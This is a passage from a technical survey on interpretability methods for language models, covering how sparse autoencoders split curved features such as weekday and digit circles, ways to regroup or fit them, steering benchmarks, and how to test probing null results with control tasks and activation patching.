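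Two entries are enough to capture a circle, provided that a constant shift keeps both activities from going negative. Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture must occur under certain conditions. Suppose the curve lies in k dimensions, k dictionary entries span those dimensions, and every pair of entries in the dictionary has a cosine similarity below 1/(2k − 1). If an ideal procedure for choosing the activities rebuilds the curve with a small error, it then relies almost entirely on those k entries. For a circle, k is 2 and the limit is 1/3, so all entries must be more than about 70° apart. Eight entries spaced evenly around a circle break the condition because neighbours are only 45° apart. A trained autoencoder only approximates the ideal procedure that the theorem assumes.

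To see what training does, they built data from 48 known shapes, including circles, helices and spheres, with four shapes in each data point. They then trained autoencoders with 512 entries, allowing between 3 and 25 to be active at once. Capture was best with about four active entries, and dilution occurred with more.

Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, with 32,768 or 65,536 entries each. For each of nine quantities, including temperature, age, colour, weekday and year, they added entries in order of how much of the remaining variance each explained. The reconstruction kept improving well after the number of entries passed the curve's embedding dimension, which indicates dilution. The entries for years also mixed two quantities, as some followed the last digit and were active every ten years, while others followed the decade. This is a much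 less clear representation than the ten features that cover Haiku's character count.

Individual dictionary entries matched only weakly across autoencoders, but the arrangement of points on a given curve matched strongly. The lack of an entry for a quantity in one dictionary is therefore poor evidence that the model doesn't represent that quantity.

### Putting the pieces back together

Engels and colleagues found the weekday circle by grouping entries with similar directions. This method can fail even on a perfect circle. In the example with four entries, neighbours are perpendicular and opposite entries have a cosine of −1, so no two entries have similar directions.

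Bhalla and colleagues instead looked at which entries are active together. They set sᵢ to 1 if entry i is active and −1 if it isn't, and fitted an *Ising model*, borrowed from physics:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

The term hᵢ accounts for how often entry i is active overall. After allowing for all the other entries, the coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if entries i and j tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Capture produces positive couplings, shattering produces negative ones, and dilution produces a mixture. The method therefore groups entries with strong couplings of either sign.

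The researchers compared five measures of similarity on nine entries, three each for colours, weekdays and temperature. Ising couplings and the probability that two entries are active together separated the groups best, while similarity of direction and ordinary correlation failed. The test is small, and the researchers had used labels to choose the entries. Without labels, the Ising method found groups for temperature, colour and political leaning, and a new one for degrees of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. The researchers had steered the model along several of the known curves, but they report no such test for the new one. They consider regrouping a workaround.

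Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, tested regrouping on 128 synthetic features, half of them curved. Single entries recovered the features with an average R² of 0.36. Two regrouping methods raised the average to 0.60 and 0.65 when features occurred independently, but only to 0.41 and 0.59 when some tended to occur together, as concepts in text usually do.

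Alternatively, the basic unit can be a small subspace instead of a direction, so that one unit can hold a whole circle. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) introduced *block-sparse featurizers*, which use such units. On synthetic data, the units recovered individual features with an R² of 0.93–0.97, compared with about 0.53 for a sparse autoencoder. In tests by Jerpelea and Ananthram, the R² was 0.77, whether or not features occurred together. Some curves were still split between two blocks, and a new rule for choosing blocks raised the share of well-recovered features from 77% to 90%. Both studies applied the method to image models, so they don't show how well it recovers curves in language models.

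### Tangents and clusters

Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026), in *How to Track Your Tangent Space*, separate curved features from straight ones by their local shape. When a straight feature gets stronger, its contribution to the activation moves in the direction it already points. When a feature moves along a circle centred on the origin, each small step is perpendicular to the direction of its contribution. Projecting an activation onto its tangent space, the set of directions in which it can locally change, therefore keeps straight features and removes circular ones.

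The test used a small network trained to add modulo 53 and to reproduce eight other values. Keeping only the tangent part preserved the reproduced values but reduced addition to chance. Keeping only the rest preserved addition but badly damaged the reproduced values. A sparse autoencoder with 28 entries used 22 of them to cover the network's two circles. The network was an easy case because its circles were nearly perfect and it had enough dimensions to keep everything perpendicular.

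In *Beyond Linear Concepts*, Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026) applied a clustering method from computer vision to language models. They reduced activations at 100,000 tokens to 50 dimensions with UMAP, which is designed to keep neighbouring points together. They then used HDBSCAN to group the points in dense regions, leaving the others unassigned. They treated each group as a concept, to which a token can belong in varying degrees.

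Specht and colleagues validated the groups in three ways. They first measured coverage, the share of tokens that fell into some group. Median coverage was 45%, and it declined from about 65% in early layers to 40% in later ones. They then measured how well the groups were separated, using a standard scale from −1 to 1, and the median was 0.27. Finally, they compared the groupings of different layers, expecting adjacent layers to be the most alike. This held for 99.7% of layers with their new similarity measure, but also for 97.8% to 100% with three older ones. The new measure made adjacent layers stand out more, at 2.5 standard deviations above a layer's average similarity, compared with 1.9 for the best older measure.

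These checks support using the groups to compare layers and models, as Specht and colleagues do. They don't establish that the groups are curves. The method gives no position along a group, and it could put each weekday in its own group. The researchers didn't test it on known curves or intervene on the activations. Since over half of all tokens belong to no group, failing to find a quantity this way is weak evidence that it is absent.

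### Whether fitted curves beat flat subspaces

Once researchers have located a concept, they can describe it with a direction, a flat subspace or a fitted curve. *MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) compared ten methods on six concepts (animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years) in four models. The researchers drew points from each recovered shape, moved the model's activation towards each point while it answered an unrelated prompt, and had another language model judge the text. The score, from 0 to 2, combines how clearly the concept appears, how many of its values are covered, how fluent the text is, and whether it still follows the prompt.

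In Gemma-3-1B, flat subspaces scored 1.54–1.59 on average across concepts, compared with 1.04 for the better of two single directions and 0.99 for directions from a sparse autoencoder. Much of the subspaces' advantage came from centring them on the concept's average activation, since points scattered around that average in random directions scored 1.39. This baseline did substantially worse in the other models, however.

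The researchers fitted curves only for days because the method needs ordered values. The table shows the scores for days in the three larger models.

| Method | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve fitted to all seven days | 1.93 | 1.71 | 1.73 |
| Curve fitted with some days left out | 1.84 | 1.69 | 1.64 |
| Best flat subspace | 1.84 | 1.81 | 1.72 |
| Best single direction | 1.33 | 1.39 | 0.73 |
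| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.87 | 1.86 | 1.80 |

The flat subspaces also had some days left out, so the second row is the fair comparison. In that row, the curve tied once and lost twice. With all seven days, the curve won clearly in Gemma-3-27B, but drawing points evenly along a curve that passes through every day also helps produce all seven names. These results fit Appapogu and colleagues' description of curves as competitive where they apply.

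The benchmark measures control over the model's output, not how accurately a probe reads a quantity. It also can't score a method on positions between days, where a curve could have an advantage over a list of seven points.

### Working through a null result

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model has computed the answer by the end of the prompt "The last digit of 23 + 45 is". At that token, the model represents the ten possible answers as points spaced evenly around a circle, with a little noise. A linear probe for the digit reaches an R² of at most 0.63. Rounded to whole numbers, its predictions are right about one time in ten, no better than guessing. The researcher could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent the digit.

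The easiest check is to train probes for other functions of the digit on the same activations, such as parity and the sine and cosine at several periods. This tests whether the activations encode the digit even though a weighted sum can't read its value directly. Here the probes predict the sine and cosine at period 10 almost perfectly, which overturns the null result.

If the digits were spaced unevenly, or the researcher hadn't thought of a circle, those targets might fail too. The next step is to use several readout dimensions, either with a classifier that has one weight vector per digit or with the Manifold Probe, which learns its own target functions. If that also fails, the reason can't be that the researcher guessed the wrong function. Dictionary entries that are active for only some digits can also suggest what to try.

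Repeating the probes at other token positions and layers rules out the explanation that the model holds the digit elsewhere or computes it later. If the model goes on to write the correct digit, the researcher can test the probe itself at the final layer. There the model chooses its next token using one weighted sum per token, apart from a rescaling, so a probe that fails there is faulty or has too little data. Searching many positions and layers also produces some high scores by chance. With 280 independent probes, 200 test examples each and no signal, the best probe would score about 16% on ten digits, so the researcher has to confirm the best result on fresh data.

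A linear probe can score poorly because it had too few training examples. Suppose a probe with 3,584 weights would predict the cosine with an R² of 0.5 given unlimited data. If the activations and errors are normally distributed and the probe is fitted by ordinary least squares, its average R² on new examples would be about −0.77 after training on 5,000 examples, 0.22 after 10,000 and 0.39 after 20,000. A penalty on large weights reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The researcher should therefore train on samples of increasing size and see whether the score is still rising. Adding an artificial circle of known radius to the activations shows how weak a signal the probe could have detected. Together, these tests rule out too little data as the reason for missing a signal above that strength.

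### Flexible probes and control tasks

If every linear probe fails, the digit may still be present in a form that no weighted sum can read. A small neural network can test this, but it may succeed by learning the task itself rather than by reading the digit from the model's activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed also training the same probe on a control task with random labels. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. In their study of grammatical labels, linear probes were relatively selective, but neural-network probes with popular settings had very low selectivity. Using smaller networks, fewer training examples or a penalty on large weights raised selectivity with little loss of accuracy.

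*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses the same method of giving each distinct word a random label and keeping that label wherever the word appears. In the digit example, the researcher would give each sum, such as 23 + 45, a random digit and keep it in every prompt that contains the sum. A probe that scores 92% on the real digits and 85% on the random ones may simply have memorised which label goes with each sum. Testing the probe on sums absent from its training data rules out this explanation more directly.

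Randomising the ten digits instead, for example by relabelling every 3 as 8, would be a mistake, because a probe could learn the random labels from the model's representation of the digit. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a related problem. Its probe scored 74% on random word labels, which would have made it the least selective of those tested, but the paper's other evidence suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that success on random labels must be due to the probe rather than the representation.

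The case for flexible probes is that any probe's score is only a lower bound on how much information the activations contain. A better probe can find more of that information, so its failure is a stronger null result. Pimentel and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, also object that control tasks are unlike language. A control task gives each word a single label, so the best strategy is to memorise the labels, whereas in language a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb.

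The objection to flexible probes is that they may compute something the model doesn't. If attention has copied 23 and 45 to the last token, the probe can add them itself. It would work on new sums and fail on random labels, so it would pass the control task. The control rules out memorisation, but it doesn't rule out the probe doing the computation. Comparing layers can help, as it did in Sun and colleagues' study of Gemma 2 2B, because a probe that did the addition itself would succeed at the first layer where it could read both inputs.

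Pimentel and colleagues had challenged the distinction between a rich representation and a probe that learns the task. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) defend it in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, and also show that the two sides' controls are equivalent ways of choosing a probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that has to learn a complicated rule needs more bits than one that learns a simple rule, even if both are equally accurate. Unlike accuracy, this measure was stable across ten probe settings.

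### The causal test and what it leaves open

The last check copies an activation from one run to another, so it doesn't depend on a probe. The researcher runs the model on a second prompt, "The last digit of 23 + 41 is", and copies the whole middle-layer activation at its final token into the same layer of the first run. If the answer changes from 8 to 4, that activation carries either the digit or something later layers use to compute it, such as the second number. To tell these apart, researchers can look for the layer where swapping an input stops working and swapping the answer starts to work, as Feucht and colleagues did in Llama-3.1-8B.

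If patching a position doesn't change the answer, we can rule out that the model uses the digit there in a form none of the probes could read, unless it also stores a copy elsewhere. Patching several positions at once tests for copies, but patching enough of them replaces one prompt with the other.

Even if every check fails, the model may still represent the digit. It could represent the digit without using it in this task, in which case replacing activations wouldn't change the answer. It could represent the digit only in other kinds of prompt, too weakly for the probes to detect, or across several tokens, so that no single activation determines it. A small network trained on a limited sample might also miss a more complicated encoding. The researcher can claim only that, on these prompts and at these places, none of these probes found a digit signal above a stated strength, and replacing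 the activations didn't change the answer.
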